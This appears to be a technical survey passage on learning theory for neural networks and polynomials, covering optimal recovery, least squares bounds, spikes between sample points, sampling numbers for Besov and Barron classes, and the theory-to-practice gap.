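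The centre is usually hard to find, but we don't need it. Any function in $\mathcal H_Y$ lies within $R$ of the centre, as does $h$, so the two are at most $2R$ apart. Foucart (2025) gives a modern statement of this result in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonlinear Estimation with Convex Models*: a method whose output always agrees with both the data and the model has at most twice the best possible worst-case error.

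For example, let $\mathcal H$ be the functions with slope between −1 and 1, and suppose two samples 0.2 apart both have the value 0. Between them the target can rise to 0.1 or fall to −0.1. Returning zero there is the best choice, with an error of at most 0.1. A learner that returns the function rising to 0.1 when the target falls to −0.1 is wrong by 0.2 at the midpoint, so the factor of 2 is sometimes exact.

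The two tents agree at every sample, so no method can distinguish them from the samples. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, call a large function that is zero at every sample point a fooling function. If $\mathcal H$ is convex and contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the size of the largest fooling function equals the best possible worst-case error, up to a factor of 2. So to bound the error, it is enough to show that every function in $\mathcal H$ that is zero at the samples is small.

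### A bound for least squares

Real candidates rarely fit the data perfectly, so we need a version of this for functions that are small at the samples without being zero. Let $\mathcal F$ be any set of candidate functions, which need not contain $h$. Suppose that for some constant $C$

$$\|g\| \le C\,\|g\|_n \qquad\text{for every difference } g = f_1 - f_2 \text{ of two candidates,}$$

where $\|g\|_n$ is the root mean square of $g$ over the sample points. This is the half of norm equivalence that matters most here. For any candidate $f$, the triangle inequality gives

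$$\|h-\hat f_n\| \le \|h-f\| + \|f-\hat f_n\| \le \|h-f\| + C\,\|f-\hat f_n\|_n .$$

The least squares fit $\hat f_n$ is at least as close to the data as $f$ is, so $\|f - \hat f_n\|_n \le \|f-h\|_n + \|h-\hat f_n\|_n \le 2\|f-h\|_n$. Neither norm of $h - f$ can exceed its largest value at any input, and therefore

$$\|h-\hat f_n\| \le (1+2C)\,\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|h-f\|_\infty .$$

Krieg and Ullrich prove this for arbitrary sets $\mathcal F$, convex or not. The number of samples does not appear in the bound. If some candidate is within 0.001 of the target everywhere and $C = \sqrt2$, the error is at most 0.0038. If the target is a candidate, the error is zero.

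The $1/\sqrt n$ term disappears because the assumption is about relative error. The sample norm of $g$ may be wrong by a factor of $C$, so the absolute error is small when $g$ is small, whereas a Rademacher bound over the whole class allows the same absolute error for every function. An unlucky sample can still violate the inequality, but this affects the probability that the bound holds, not the size of the bound.

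In general, the $L^2$ distance cannot replace the uniform distance on the right-hand side. In an example from *Optimal Learning* (Binev, Bonito and colleagues, 2022), the only candidates are the constants 0 and 1, and the target function equals 1 at the sample points but drops to 0 just beside them. Its $L^2$ distance from the constant 0 is almost zero, but its data match the constant 1.

If the outputs contain noise $\eta_i$, the same steps add $2C\|\eta\|_n$ to the bound. This term does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the argument in this form is for exact or nearly exact data.

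### Linear spaces

The simplest candidates are all the combinations of $N$ fixed functions, such as the outputs of $N$ neurons with fixed inner weights. Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011), in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations*, worked out how many random samples make the inequality hold. Choose a basis $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$ that is orthonormal under $\mu$, and write $g = \sum_j c_j\phi_j$. Then $\|g\|^2 = \sum_j c_j^2$, while

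$$\|g\|_n^2 = \sum_{j,k} c_j c_k\, G_{jk}, \qquad G_{jk} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_j(X_i)\phi_k(X_i).$$

The expected value of the matrix $G$ is the identity, so the two norms are close for every $g$ at once when $G$ is close to the identity. A bound on sums of random matrices then gives

$$\mathbb P\Big(\big|\|g\|_n^2 - \|g\|^2\big| > \tfrac12\|g\|^2 \text{ for some } g\Big) \le 2N\exp\Big(-\frac{0.108\,n}{K_N}\Big), \qquad K_N = \sup_x\sum_{j=1}^N\phi_j(x)^2 .$$

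Outside this event, $C = \sqrt2$ works.

The number $K_N$ is the largest squared value that a function in the space with norm 1 can take at a single point. A large $K_N$ means that the space contains tall, narrow functions, which a random sample can easily miss. The sum's average over $x$ is $N$, so $K_N$ is never below $N$. It equals $N$ for functions that are constant on each of $N$ equally likely intervals, and then about $N\log N$ samples suffice. For $N = 100$, about 9,200 samples bring the bound on the failure probability down to 1%. The logarithm is necessary in this case because a function that is non-zero on only one interval has sample norm zero if that interval contains no sample, and it takes about 520 random draws on average to hit all 100 intervals.

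Polynomials need many more samples. For uniform inputs on $[-1,1]$ and polynomials of degree below $N$, $K_N = N^2$, because such polynomials can be very large near the endpoints. With $N = 100$, the same bound requires about 915,000 samples. Xu and Zhang (2024) proved in *Stability of Least Squares Approximation under Random Sampling* that the number of uniform samples must grow like $N^2$, so most of this increase is unavoidable. If the inputs follow the Chebyshev distribution, which puts more points near the endpoints, $K_N$ is only $2N-1$, and about 18,000 samples are enough. When there are as many coefficients as samples, the polynomial through exact, equally spaced samples of an infinitely smooth function can fail to converge to that function, which is known as the Runge phenomenon.

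Cohen and colleagues also proved a sharper bound for one fixed target, which uses the best $L^2$ error instead of the best uniform error. The $L^2$ error suffices because the target is fixed before the samples are drawn, so the samples are unlikely to fall on the points where the space approximates it poorly. For $n = 10{,}000$, $K_N$ up to 39 and a target bounded by 1, the expected squared error of a clipped least squares fit is at most 1.016 times the best possible squared error, plus $8 \times 10^{-8}$.

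The usual regression bound for the same space multiplies $N\log n/n$, which is 0.036 here, by the larger of the noise variance and the square of the bound on the target, so this term remains even when the data have no noise. In the version of Cohen and colleagues, the corresponding term is $8V^2N/n$, which is zero when the noise variance $V^2$ is zero.

The points need not be random. According to Krieg and Ullrich, every space of dimension $N$ has a set of $4N$ points for which the least squares error is at most three times the best uniform error. For polynomials with 100 coefficients, that is 400 points instead of 915,000.

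### Sparse expansions

A linear space has to be chosen in advance, but sometimes we know only that a few functions from a long list are enough. Suppose the candidates are all linear combinations of at most $s$ functions from a list of $D$ bounded orthonormal functions, such as sines and cosines. The difference of two candidates uses at most $2s$ functions, so the inequality has to hold for every choice of $2s$ functions from the list. The two-sided version of this condition is the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

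Krieg and Ullrich report that on the order of $s\log^2 s\,\log D$ random samples achieve this with high probability. For $s = 10$ and a million functions, this expression is about 730, not counting an unspecified constant factor. Least squares over the whole list needs at least a million samples to have a unique solution. With the constants in their version, $C$ is about 1.15, so the error is at most 3.3 times the best uniform error that any $s$ functions from the list can achieve.

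Finding the best ten functions out of a million by trial would require comparing about $10^{53}$ combinations. The usual substitute is the square-root Lasso, which minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients plus a multiple of the root of the summed squared residuals. The multiple does not depend on the noise level. The problem is convex, and its error bound has the same form with a different constant. But no one knows a feasible way to check that a particular set of random points has the restricted isometry property, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

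### Spikes between the sample points

For neural networks whose inner weights can change freely, the inequality fails. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent of height $H$ around any point $t$:

$$g(x) = \frac H\delta\big[\sigma(x-t+\delta) - 2\,\sigma(x-t) + \sigma(x-t-\delta)\big].$$

This function is zero outside the interval from $t-\delta$ to $t+\delta$, so $\|g\|_n = 0$ if that interval contains no sample. If the inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, the true norm satisfies $\|g\|^2 = \delta H^2/3$. With 10,000 samples, the average gap between neighbouring samples is 0.0002, so a spike with $\delta = 0.0001$ fits into a typical gap. Its squared norm is 0.000033 if its height is 1, and 33 if its height is 1,000. In several dimensions, we can build the same spike by replacing $x$ with $v\cdot x$, for a direction $v$ in which no two samples have the same value of $v\cdot x$.

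The spike $g$ is zero at every sample, so no constant $C$ can satisfy $\|g\| \le C\cdot 0$. More samples do not help, because there is always a gap between them where a spike fits. If the target is zero, both the zero function and the spike fit the data exactly, and least squares cannot distinguish them. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the same point about over-parameterised learning in general. It derives a least squares bound with a constant like $1+2C$ and notes that the constant is infinite once the network can interpolate the data, so something must be added to least squares.

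This does not contradict the proof based on the number of neurons, which holds for arbitrarily large weights. That proof uses clipped predictions, so a spike has height at most 1, and three neurons can fill only one gap. The resulting squared error of 0.000033 is well below the estimate $N/n = 0.0003$. The error can be large when the predictions are unclipped or the network has enough neurons to fill many gaps.

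### A limit on the weights restores the inequality, with some slack

The spike above has outer weights of total size $4H/\delta$, and each inner weight vector has length at least 1. If the total weight is at most $M$, its height is therefore at most $M\delta/4$. For $M = 10$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the height is at most 0.00025 and the squared norm is at most about $2\times10^{-12}$. The spike still vanishes at every sample, so there is still no constant $C$, but the spike is now tiny.

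The localised proof of Yang and Zhou allows for such functions through the slack $\epsilon_n^2$ in its inequality $\|g\|^2 \le 2\,\|g\|_n^2 + \epsilon_n^2$. If we take square roots and put this into the derivation for least squares, the bound for exact data becomes

$$\|h-\hat f_n\| \le (1+2\sqrt2)\,\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|h-f\|_\infty + \epsilon_n .$$

The slack is a complexity term, because $\epsilon_n$ is a fixed point of the local Rademacher complexity. When the size of $g$ is well above $\epsilon_n$, the samples estimate it correctly up to a factor. Below $\epsilon_n$, the proof doesn't rule out that a nonzero $g$ is zero at every sample point.

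For fixed $M$, $\epsilon_n^2$ has the same order as the minimax error for noisy data, up to logarithms, so the proof gives no better rate for exact data. The bound is probably far from tight in that case. In one dimension, a spike in a typical gap has a squared norm of order $M^2/n^3$, while the slack is of order $n^{-4/5}$ for fixed $M$. The optimal rate for recovering functions from exact data is a separate question.

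Using a single slack for the whole class, without localisation, gives a much worse bound. If $\|g\|^2$ and $\|g\|_n^2$ differ by at most $\Delta$ for all $g$, then any candidate that matches exact data has squared error at most $\Delta$. Krieg and Ullrich describe a general bound of this kind, based on metric entropy, which never gives an error below order $n^{-1/4}$, however small the class is. This corresponds to a squared error of order $n^{-1/2}$, the same limit as for the global Rademacher bound.

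### Networks that imitate polynomials

Another way to exclude spikes is to fix the hidden layers, so that training cannot move a neuron into a gap. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) surveys results of this type under the name "practical existence theory". Ordinary existence theorems show that some network approximates the target well, and practical ones also show that solving a specified training problem finds such a network from a limited number of samples.

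The targets come from differential equations with many parameters, possibly infinitely many. The function $h$ maps the parameters, each between −1 and 1, to a feature of the solution, and computing each value of $h$ requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation. In many of these problems $h$ is holomorphic, meaning it extends smoothly to complex values of its inputs. It must also become smoother in its later inputs. A number $b_j$ limits how rough $h$ can be in its $j$-th input, and the summability exponent $q$, between 0 and 1, is a power for which $\sum_j b_j^q$ is finite. For example, if $b_j = j^{-3}$, then $q = 1/2$ works. A smaller $q$ means that the later inputs matter less.

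For such functions, the best combination of $s$ polynomials has an error of order $s^{1/2-1/q}$, regardless of the number of inputs. No method that uses $n$ samples can do better than order $n^{1/2-1/q}$, even if all the $b_j$ are known and each measurement can depend on the previous ones. The inputs must also be in rough order of importance, because if the important ones can be anywhere in an infinite list, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks to zero.

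Reaching this limit takes more than ordinary sparsity. Polynomials of degree below $s$ in the first input alone already need about $s^2$ uniform samples, as we saw. If $n$ has to grow like $s^2$, then the exponent is halved, from $-3/2$ to $-3/4$ at $q = 1/2$. The solution is to count each polynomial by the square of its largest value, so that a polynomial of degree 10 in one input counts as 21. Sets of polynomials with total count $k$ still achieve an error of order $k^{1/2-1/q}$, and the number of samples they need is proportional to $k$ up to logarithms. The resulting method penalises each coefficient in proportion to the largest value of its polynomial, and its error is of order

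$$\Big(\frac{n}{(\log n)^4}\Big)^{\frac12-\frac1q} .$$

Adcock and colleagues extend this to networks by setting the hidden-layer weights by hand to approximate the polynomials closely. Training changes only the final layer's weights, with a penalty whose strength depends only on $n$. Any network that minimises the penalised loss satisfies the error bound above. If training stops early, the bound grows only by a multiple of the remaining gap to the minimum.

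At $q = 1/2$ the rate is $n^{-3/2}$ up to logarithms. Adcock and colleagues say that existing analyses of networks in which all layers are trained can reach at best $n^{-1/2}$, whatever $q$ is. In squared error this is $1/n$, the limit that Cohen and colleagues found in the usual regression bound. At 10,000 samples the two rates are 0.000001 and 0.01, but including the logarithms, which replace $n$ with $n/(\log n)^4$, raises the faster bound to 0.61. With all constants set to 1, the faster bound drops below $n^{-1/2}$ only at about 24 million samples, far more than anyone could obtain from computationally intensive simulations. The constants are unknown, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

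Computation is another obstacle. The polynomial method needs a list of all the polynomials that might matter, and each optimisation step takes about $n^{3+\log_2 n}$ operations, or around $10^{39}$ for a thousand samples. It is an open problem whether any method can reach such accuracy with a number of operations polynomial in $n$.

The theorem does not show that networks do better than the polynomials they imitate, and Adcock and colleagues say that it does not explain how well fully trained networks perform. It does prove that good architectures and training problems exist, and it shows that the $n^{-1/2}$ limit comes from the method of analysis, not from networks themselves. They argue for training all the layers on grounds of flexibility, since networks can also approximate functions with jumps, for which polynomials are a poor choice.

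### Penalties and over-parameterised networks

Binev and colleagues take a more general route, in which the hidden layers need not be fixed and a larger network does no harm. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of functions with $\|f\|_{\mathcal H} \le 1$ for some norm, such as the variation norm. Let $\mathcal F$ be a set of networks large enough to contain, for every target in $\mathcal H$, a function $f$ that also lies in $\mathcal H$ and is within $\delta$ of the target everywhere. The method minimises

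$$\|h-f\|_n + \lambda\,\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$$

over $\mathcal F$. For the variation norm, the penalty is in effect a penalty on the total weight of the network.

The proof compares the minimiser $\hat f$ with the function $f$ that is close to the target:

$$\|h-\hat f\|_n + \lambda\,\|\hat f\|_{\mathcal H} \le \|h-f\|_n + \lambda\,\|f\|_{\mathcal H} \le \delta + \lambda .$$

If $\delta \le \lambda^2$, then $\hat f$ fits the samples to within $\lambda + \lambda^2$ and has norm at most $1 + \lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.01$, these bounds are 0.0101 and 1.01. So $\hat f$ almost matches the data and almost belongs to the model class, and the argument from optimal recovery applies. If the Chebyshev radius is nonzero, then for any constant $C > 2$ the error is at most $C$ times the radius once $\lambda$ is small enough. It is enough to come within a small multiple of $\lambda^2$ of the minimum.

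The proof does not require a norm inequality for the differences between candidates. A tall spike between the samples does not invalidate the bound because its norm is too large. The number of neurons matters only through $\delta$, which shrinks as the network grows, so over-parameterisation helps.

The theorem does not say how small $\lambda$ has to be for a given class, and Binev and colleagues show that there is no general answer. They work it out for functions of one variable whose slope $f'$ satisfies $\int |f'|^{3/2} \le 1$, which they approximate by piecewise linear functions. Their analysis requires on the order of $n^5$ breakpoints for $n$ samples, or about 100 million for 40 samples. Their experiment used only 80 breakpoints to recover $\tfrac14\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$ from 40 random exact samples. Without the penalty, gradient descent found a function that fitted the data but oscillated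 strongly between the samples. With $\lambda = 0.0046$ the error was 0.011, about a tenth of the error without the penalty. Joining the data points with straight lines would have been enough here, since the resulting function lies in the class and matches the data. The candidate functions formed a linear space and were not neural networks, so the experiment tests the penalty rather than the use of networks.

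Binev and colleagues do not cover random noise, and their theorem compares the error with the best possible one without giving the size of either. They did not know how large the best possible error is for the classes of functions that suit one-hidden-layer networks. Their only upper bound for these classes, of order $n^{-1/4}$, comes from an argument supplied by Jonathan Siegel that uses the Rademacher complexity of the class.

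## How fast can learning be when the samples carry little noise?

The minimax rates in the earlier sections assume a fixed noise level. With less noise the best achievable error is smaller, so a bound that matches the optimal rate for noisy data can be far above the best achievable error for clean data. Errors in this section are again unsquared $L^2$ distances unless stated otherwise, and $V$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

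### A rate that includes the noise level

For a target with $s$ derivatives in $d$ dimensions, statisticians proved an optimal error of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ at any fixed noise level, and approximation theorists proved $n^{-s/d}$ for exact samples. Letting $V$ go to zero in the statistical result does not produce the other one, because its constants depend on $V$ in an unspecified way. DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, found a single formula for both cases. For Gaussian noise and Besov classes, which measure smoothness in an averaged sense, the best worst-case error is of order

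$$n^{-\frac sd} + \left(\frac{V^2}{n}\right)^{\frac{s}{2s+d}},$$

and the constants depend on neither $n$ nor $V$. The formula holds for $V^2 \le n$. With more noise than that, returning the zero function is already optimal up to a constant.

When $d = 1$, $s = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the first term is 0.001 whatever the noise. The second term is 0.001 when $V = 0.001$, about 0.02 when $V = 0.1$, and 0.1 when $V = 1$.

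The two terms are equal when $n^{-s/d} = V$, and then both equal $V$. Noise starts to matter once the error from having too few points falls to the noise level, which takes $V^{-d/s}$ samples. For $V = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, that is 100 samples in one dimension but $10^{10}$ in five. So in high dimension, a little noise has no effect on the rate at any realistic sample size.

Functions with slope at most 1 follow the same formula with $s = 1$. In three dimensions, an error of 0.1 (a squared error of 0.01) takes $10^5$ samples when $V = 1$, as we found earlier, but only about 1,000 when $V$ is 0.1 or less. The global Rademacher bound guarantees this error only with $10^8$ samples, even with exact data, because it depends on the range of the outputs and not on the noise.

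The second term comes from balancing entropy against information, as Yang and Barron do, but keeping the dependence on $V$. The metric entropy is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, and setting it equal to $n\varepsilon^2/V^2$ gives $\varepsilon = (V^2/n)^{s/(2s+d)}$. This goes to zero as $V$ does, because exact real numbers can carry unlimited information. The term $n^{-s/d}$ arises because the function can vary between the sample points.

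### Besov classes

A Besov class limits the size of a function's differences. These are differences of order $r$, the smallest whole number above $s$, so for $s < 1$ they are the first differences $f(x+h) - f(x)$. Roughly, $f$ belongs to the class if the $L_p$ norm of its $r$-th difference, $\big(\int |\cdot|^p\big)^{1/p}$, is at most $|h|^s$ for every step $h$. A third index refines the definition but does not change the rate. DeVore and colleagues require $s > d/p$, which makes the functions continuous, so their values at points are meaningful.

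The number $p$ determines how concentrated the roughness can be. The function $|x|$ has one kink, so its higher differences are of size $|h|$ on an interval of length about $|h|$ and zero elsewhere. Their $L_p$ norm is of order $|h|^{1+1/p}$. The function therefore has smoothness 1 for $p = \infty$, where the norm measures the largest difference, and smoothness 2 for $p = 1$, where it measures their average size.

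The formula above is for $p \ge 2$. For smaller $p$, the first term becomes $n^{-s/d + 1/p - 1/2}$, which is larger, and the second stays the same. This case includes the variation space in one dimension, which lies between two Besov classes with $s = 2$ and $p = 1$. The best error is thus of order

$$n^{-3/2} + \left(\frac{V^2}{n}\right)^{2/5}.$$

At fixed noise the squared error is $n^{-4/5}$, the minimax rate from the earlier tables. With exact data it is $n^{-3}$, the order of the squared norm of a spike that fits between two neighbouring samples and obeys the weight limit. At 10,000 samples these rates are 0.00063 and $10^{-12}$. The localised proof gives only the $n^{-4/5}$ rate even for exact data, so at this sample size it overstates the best squared error by a factor of several hundred million.

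### Fitting polynomials at many scales

DeVore and colleagues attain the rate with samples on a regular grid. At level $k$, their algorithm cuts the unit cube into $2^{kd}$ equal cubes and uses least squares to fit a polynomial of degree below $r$ to the samples in each. It then subtracts the fit at each level from the fit at the next finer level. The coefficients of these differences describe the detail that each level adds.

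For a smooth target the true coefficients shrink with the level, like $2^{-ks}$ on average. The noise in them grows, because a cube at level $k$ contains only $n2^{-kd}$ samples, and averaging over so few leaves a standard deviation of about $V\,2^{kd/2}/\sqrt n$. Signal and noise are equal at the level $k^*$ where

$$2^{-k^*s} = \left(\frac{V^2}{n}\right)^{\frac{s}{2s+d}},$$

which is the second term of the rate. Up to level $k^*$ the algorithm keeps every coefficient. At finer levels it uses hard thresholding, which keeps a coefficient only if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The threshold grows with the level, and faster than the noise does, so pure noise rarely passes it.

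With $d = s = 1$ and 1,024 samples, the algorithm fits straight lines. If $V = 0.1$, then $k^* = 6$, giving 64 intervals with 16 samples each. The algorithm thresholds levels 7 and 8. Level 8 is the finest, with four samples per interval. If $V = 0.001$, then $k^* = 10$, which is beyond the finest level, so the algorithm thresholds nothing.

When $p \ge 2$, the algorithm could drop everything above $k^*$ and have the same rate. The threshold is needed for $p < 2$, where a target can have a few large coefficients worth keeping at fine levels, for example near a kink, even though most coefficients at those levels are noise. The algorithm has to know $V$, $s$ and $p$ in advance, which is a practical weakness. Its guarantee extends beyond the average error, since the probability that the noise term exceeds $t$ times its usual size falls exponentially in a power of $t$.

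### Why no method does better

The proof of the lower bound uses a separate argument for each term. For the first term, DeVore and colleagues use two functions in the class that agree at every sample point but differ by order $n^{-s/d}$ elsewhere, like the two tents in the previous section.

The second term uses bumps of height about $m^{-s}$ in $m^d$ cells, as in the lower bound for Hölder classes, but a direct argument replaces Fano's inequality. There are $K$ patterns of upward and downward bumps, with $\log K$ of order $m^d$, such that any two differ in a fixed share of the cells. Each pattern defines a function. Any method divides the possible data sets into $K$ disjoint regions, one per function, according to which function the method's answer is close to. If the data were pure noise, some region would have probability at most $1/K$. When the target is that region's function, the data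 are noise plus the vector of the function's sample values. If the squared length of this vector is below $V^2\log(K/5)$, adding it cannot raise the region's probability to 1/2, so the method misses this target at least half the time.

The squared length is at most about $n\,m^{-2s}$. Setting this bound equal to $V^2m^d$ gives a bump height of $m^{-s} = (V^2/n)^{s/(2s+d)}$. The argument works for any placement of the sample points.

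### Barron functions with exact data

For classes suited to networks with one hidden layer, Binev and colleagues did not know how small the error can be with exact data. Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, settled this, up to logarithms, for the functions that Andrew Barron studied in the early 1990s. They are mixtures of waves,

$$f(x) = \int F(\xi)\,e^{2\pi i\,x\cdot\xi}\,d\xi, \qquad \int (1+|\xi|)^s\,|F(\xi)|\,d\xi \le 1,$$

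where $F(\xi)$ is the amount of the wave with frequency vector $\xi$. High frequencies use up more of the budget, and a larger $s$ makes them more expensive. Barron's own class has $s = 1$. This is a different space from the variation space, although some authors call both the Barron space.

The sampling number is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee from $n$ exact values at points of its choice. Voigtlaender proved that for these functions it is of order

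$$n^{-\frac12-\frac sd}$$

up to a factor of $(\log n)^{4(1/2+s/d)}$ in the upper bound. In 1994 Barron had proved an error of order $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$ for an estimator based on neural networks and random points. Squared, that is the familiar $n^{-1/2}$ of the global Rademacher bound.

The table compares the errors for $d = 10$, $s = 1$ and a million samples, ignoring constants and, except in Barron's bound, logarithms. The value for fixed noise comes from the metric entropy of the class, whose exponent is $2d/(d+2s)$.

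| Setting | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Barron's network estimator | $(\log n/n)^{1/4}$ | 0.06 |
| Best possible, fixed noise | $n^{-(d+2s)/(4d+4s)}$ | 0.023 |
| Best possible, exact data | $n^{-1/2-s/d}$ | 0.00025 |

A bound that matched the optimal noisy rate would thus still be about 90 times the best error for exact data. The Rademacher bound for a best loss of zero is much closer. It is of order $R_n^2$ in squared error, and the complexity $R_n$ of this class is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors, so the bound gives an error of about 0.001.

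### Recovering a sparse sum of waves

The proof of Voigtlaender's upper bound first recovers the function $f$ on the inner half of the cube. Even a smooth function on a cube is generally not periodic, so its Fourier series can have large coefficients at high frequencies. Voigtlaender therefore multiplies $f$ by a smooth function $\varphi$ that equals 1 on the inner half and falls to 0 at the boundary. For the Fourier coefficients $c_k$ of the product, $\sum_k (1+|k|)^s|c_k|$ is bounded by a constant.

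The proof then has three steps, for a desired accuracy $\varepsilon$:

- Drop all frequencies above order $\varepsilon^{-1/s}$. By the bound on the coefficients, this changes the function by less than $\varepsilon$ at every point.
- Replace the remaining sum by one with only about $\varepsilon^{-1/(1/2+s/d)}$ waves. A theorem of DeVore and Temlyakov guarantees that such a sum exists within order $\varepsilon$. The learner does not know which waves it contains.
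- Treat the values of $\varphi f$ at the sample points as slightly wrong values of this sparse sum. Among all combinations of the candidate waves that fit the values to within $\varepsilon$ on average, choose the one with the smallest total of absolute coefficients. By the theory of compressed sensing, the coefficients are then correct to within a multiple of $\varepsilon$, provided the number of samples exceeds the number of waves by a factor of a few logarithms.

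To cover the rest of the cube, Voigtlaender divides it into boxes that get smaller towards the boundary. Each box lies in the middle of a box twice as wide that still fits inside the cube, so the same argument works there after rescaling. Smaller boxes get fewer samples, and the total number of samples has the same order as before.

In the ten-dimensional example, the sparse sum has about a million waves, and the list of candidates has about $10^{42}$. An optimisation problem with that many unknowns is far too large to solve, so the theorem describes how much information the samples contain but does not provide a usable method. The logarithmic factor raises the upper bound at a million samples from 0.00025 to 0.14, above Barron's 0.06. With both constants set to 1, the upper bound drops below Barron's only at about 45 million samples.

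### Bumps that vanish at the samples

To prove the lower bound, we divide the cube into at least $2n$ cells and put a bump in each, with a sign of our choice. At least half the cells contain no sample, so flipping the signs of their bumps does not change the data.

A sum of $K$ bumps of width $1/m$ and height $H$ has a norm of at most order $H\,m^s\sqrt K$, with a factor of $\sqrt K$ rather than $K$ because the waves that make up the different bumps partly cancel. With all $m^d \approx n$ cells in use, the height can therefore be of order $m^{-s}n^{-1/2} = n^{-1/2-s/d}$, and since the bumps fill the cube, the $L^2$ error has the same order. In a Besov class with $p \ge 2$, the bumps can have height $n^{-s/d}$ however many there are. The extra factor of $n^{-1/2}$ is why the rate for Barron functions remains useful in high dimension.

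The advantage disappears if we measure the largest error at any input. One bump can then use the whole budget and reach height $n^{-s/d}$, which is the optimal rate for uniform error. In the example it is 0.25. The metric entropy of the class has the same exponent for the uniform and the $L^2$ distance, so entropy no longer determines the best rate when the data are exact.

Voigtlaender points out several limits of the result:

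- The constants depend on $d$ and $s$ in ways the proof does not track. The fast rate might begin only at a sample size that grows quickly with the dimension.
- The learner chooses the sample points. For Sobolev classes (functions whose derivatives have bounded $L_p$ norms), random points do as well as the best ones, but for Barron functions Voigtlaender leaves this open. Random choices can't improve the rate, however, because the lower bound also covers randomised methods.
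- Linear methods cannot beat $n^{-s/d}$, even in $L^2$. In the example that is again 0.25, a thousand times the optimum.

Linear methods fail because all their outputs lie in a fixed space of dimension $n$. There are more than $2n$ cosine waves with frequencies up to order $n^{1/d}$, and a space of dimension $n$ contains at most half the squared norm of an average one. Such a wave has size $n^{-s/d}$ when scaled down to fit the budget, and linear methods lose most of it.

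### Fast approximation without fast recovery

Barron functions are easy for networks to approximate, and in $L^2$ they are also easy to recover from samples. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) showed in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* that, in general, functions that are easy to approximate need not be easy to recover. They consider all functions that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate $a$, meaning that for every $W$, some network with at most $W$ non-zero weights is within $W^{-a}$ of the function at every input. The networks have at most $L \ge 3$ layers, counting the output layer, and no weight exceeds order $W^\theta$, up to logarithms.

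One might hope that $n$ samples determine about $n$ weights, and so give an error of about $n^{-a}$. For polynomials the corresponding hope is correct. The functions that polynomials approximate quickly are the smooth ones, and samples recover them equally quickly. For networks, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved that the best error from $n$ samples, measured at the worst input, has the exponent

$$\frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{\theta L + \lfloor L/2\rfloor + a},$$

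where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down. It is below $1/d$ however large $a$ is, and it is zero if the depth may grow without limit. For $d = 5$, $a = 1$, four layers and weights of bounded size, the exponent is 1/15. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes a network with 100 weights but $10^{30}$ samples.

The spikes of the previous section are responsible again. Suppose no weight exceeds 1. A network with $W$ weights can then produce slopes up to order $W^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, because neurons in the same layer add and successive layers multiply. Consider a spike of width $1/m$ and height $H$, whose slope is about $Hm$. Networks too small to reproduce it can return zero, which is accurate enough as long as $H \le W^{-a}$. Once $W^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$ reaches $Hm$, a network can reproduce the spike exactly. The spike therefore belongs to the class if the second condition takes over before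 the first one fails, which allows a height of

$$H = m^{-\frac{a}{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor}} .$$

In five dimensions, $10^5$ samples leave room for a spike about 0.1 wide. In the example the spike is about 0.46 high, compared with 0.1 for a function with slope at most 1. As the depth grows, $H$ approaches 1, so spikes of any width can be tall, and adding samples does not rule them out at a useful rate.

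In $L^2$ the spikes matter less, because they are narrow. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that the best exponent is at least $1/(2+2/a)$ and at most

$$\frac12 + \frac{a}{\theta L+\lfloor L/2\rfloor+a},$$

which is always below 3/2. If the depth may grow without limit, though no faster than a power of $\log n$, the exponent is at most 1/2, and it approaches 1/2 as $a$ grows.

Clean data hardly help in this last case. With noisy data, counting parameters as in the earlier section on approximation rates gives a squared error of order $W/n + W^{-2a}$, up to logarithms. The best $W$ makes the unsquared error $n^{-a/(2a+1)}$. For $a = 10$ and a million samples that is 0.0014, and even with exact data no method can guarantee a rate that gives an error below 0.001. A bound designed for noisy data is therefore close to the best clean rate for deep networks of this kind, although it can be far from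 it for Besov and Barron functions.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, sharpened the limit for networks of bounded depth and weights of at most 1. Errors in the $L^p$ norm cannot fall faster than with exponent

$$\frac1p + \frac1d\cdot\frac{a}{a+\lfloor L/2\rfloor} .$$

Their proof uses a single spike with a random position and sign. Cubes that extend $\tfrac14 n^{-1/d}$ in each direction from the samples together fill at most $2^{-d}$ of the space, so a spike of that size misses all samples with probability at least 1/2. When it does, the method receives $n$ zeros and must return the same answer for both signs, so its error averaged over the two signs is at least the norm of the spike. The spike's width contributes $1/p$ to the exponent and its height contributes the rest.

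For $p = 2$ and $d = 10$, the exponent is below 0.6, compared with the earlier limit of 3/2. With a million samples, this raises the smallest possible error from $10^{-9}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, ignoring constants. The new limit on the exponent is the same as for Barron functions with $s = 1$. Whether it can be attained is an open problem.

Other choices of network do not remove the gap. Abdeljawad and Grohs (2023) proved in *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* that the exponent of the uniform error is at most of order $1/d$ for squared ReLUs. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that weight decay would not qualitatively change their results either.

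All these limits apply to the worst function in a class defined only by how well networks approximate its members. A learner who knows more about the function can do better, as with the holomorphic functions of the previous section.

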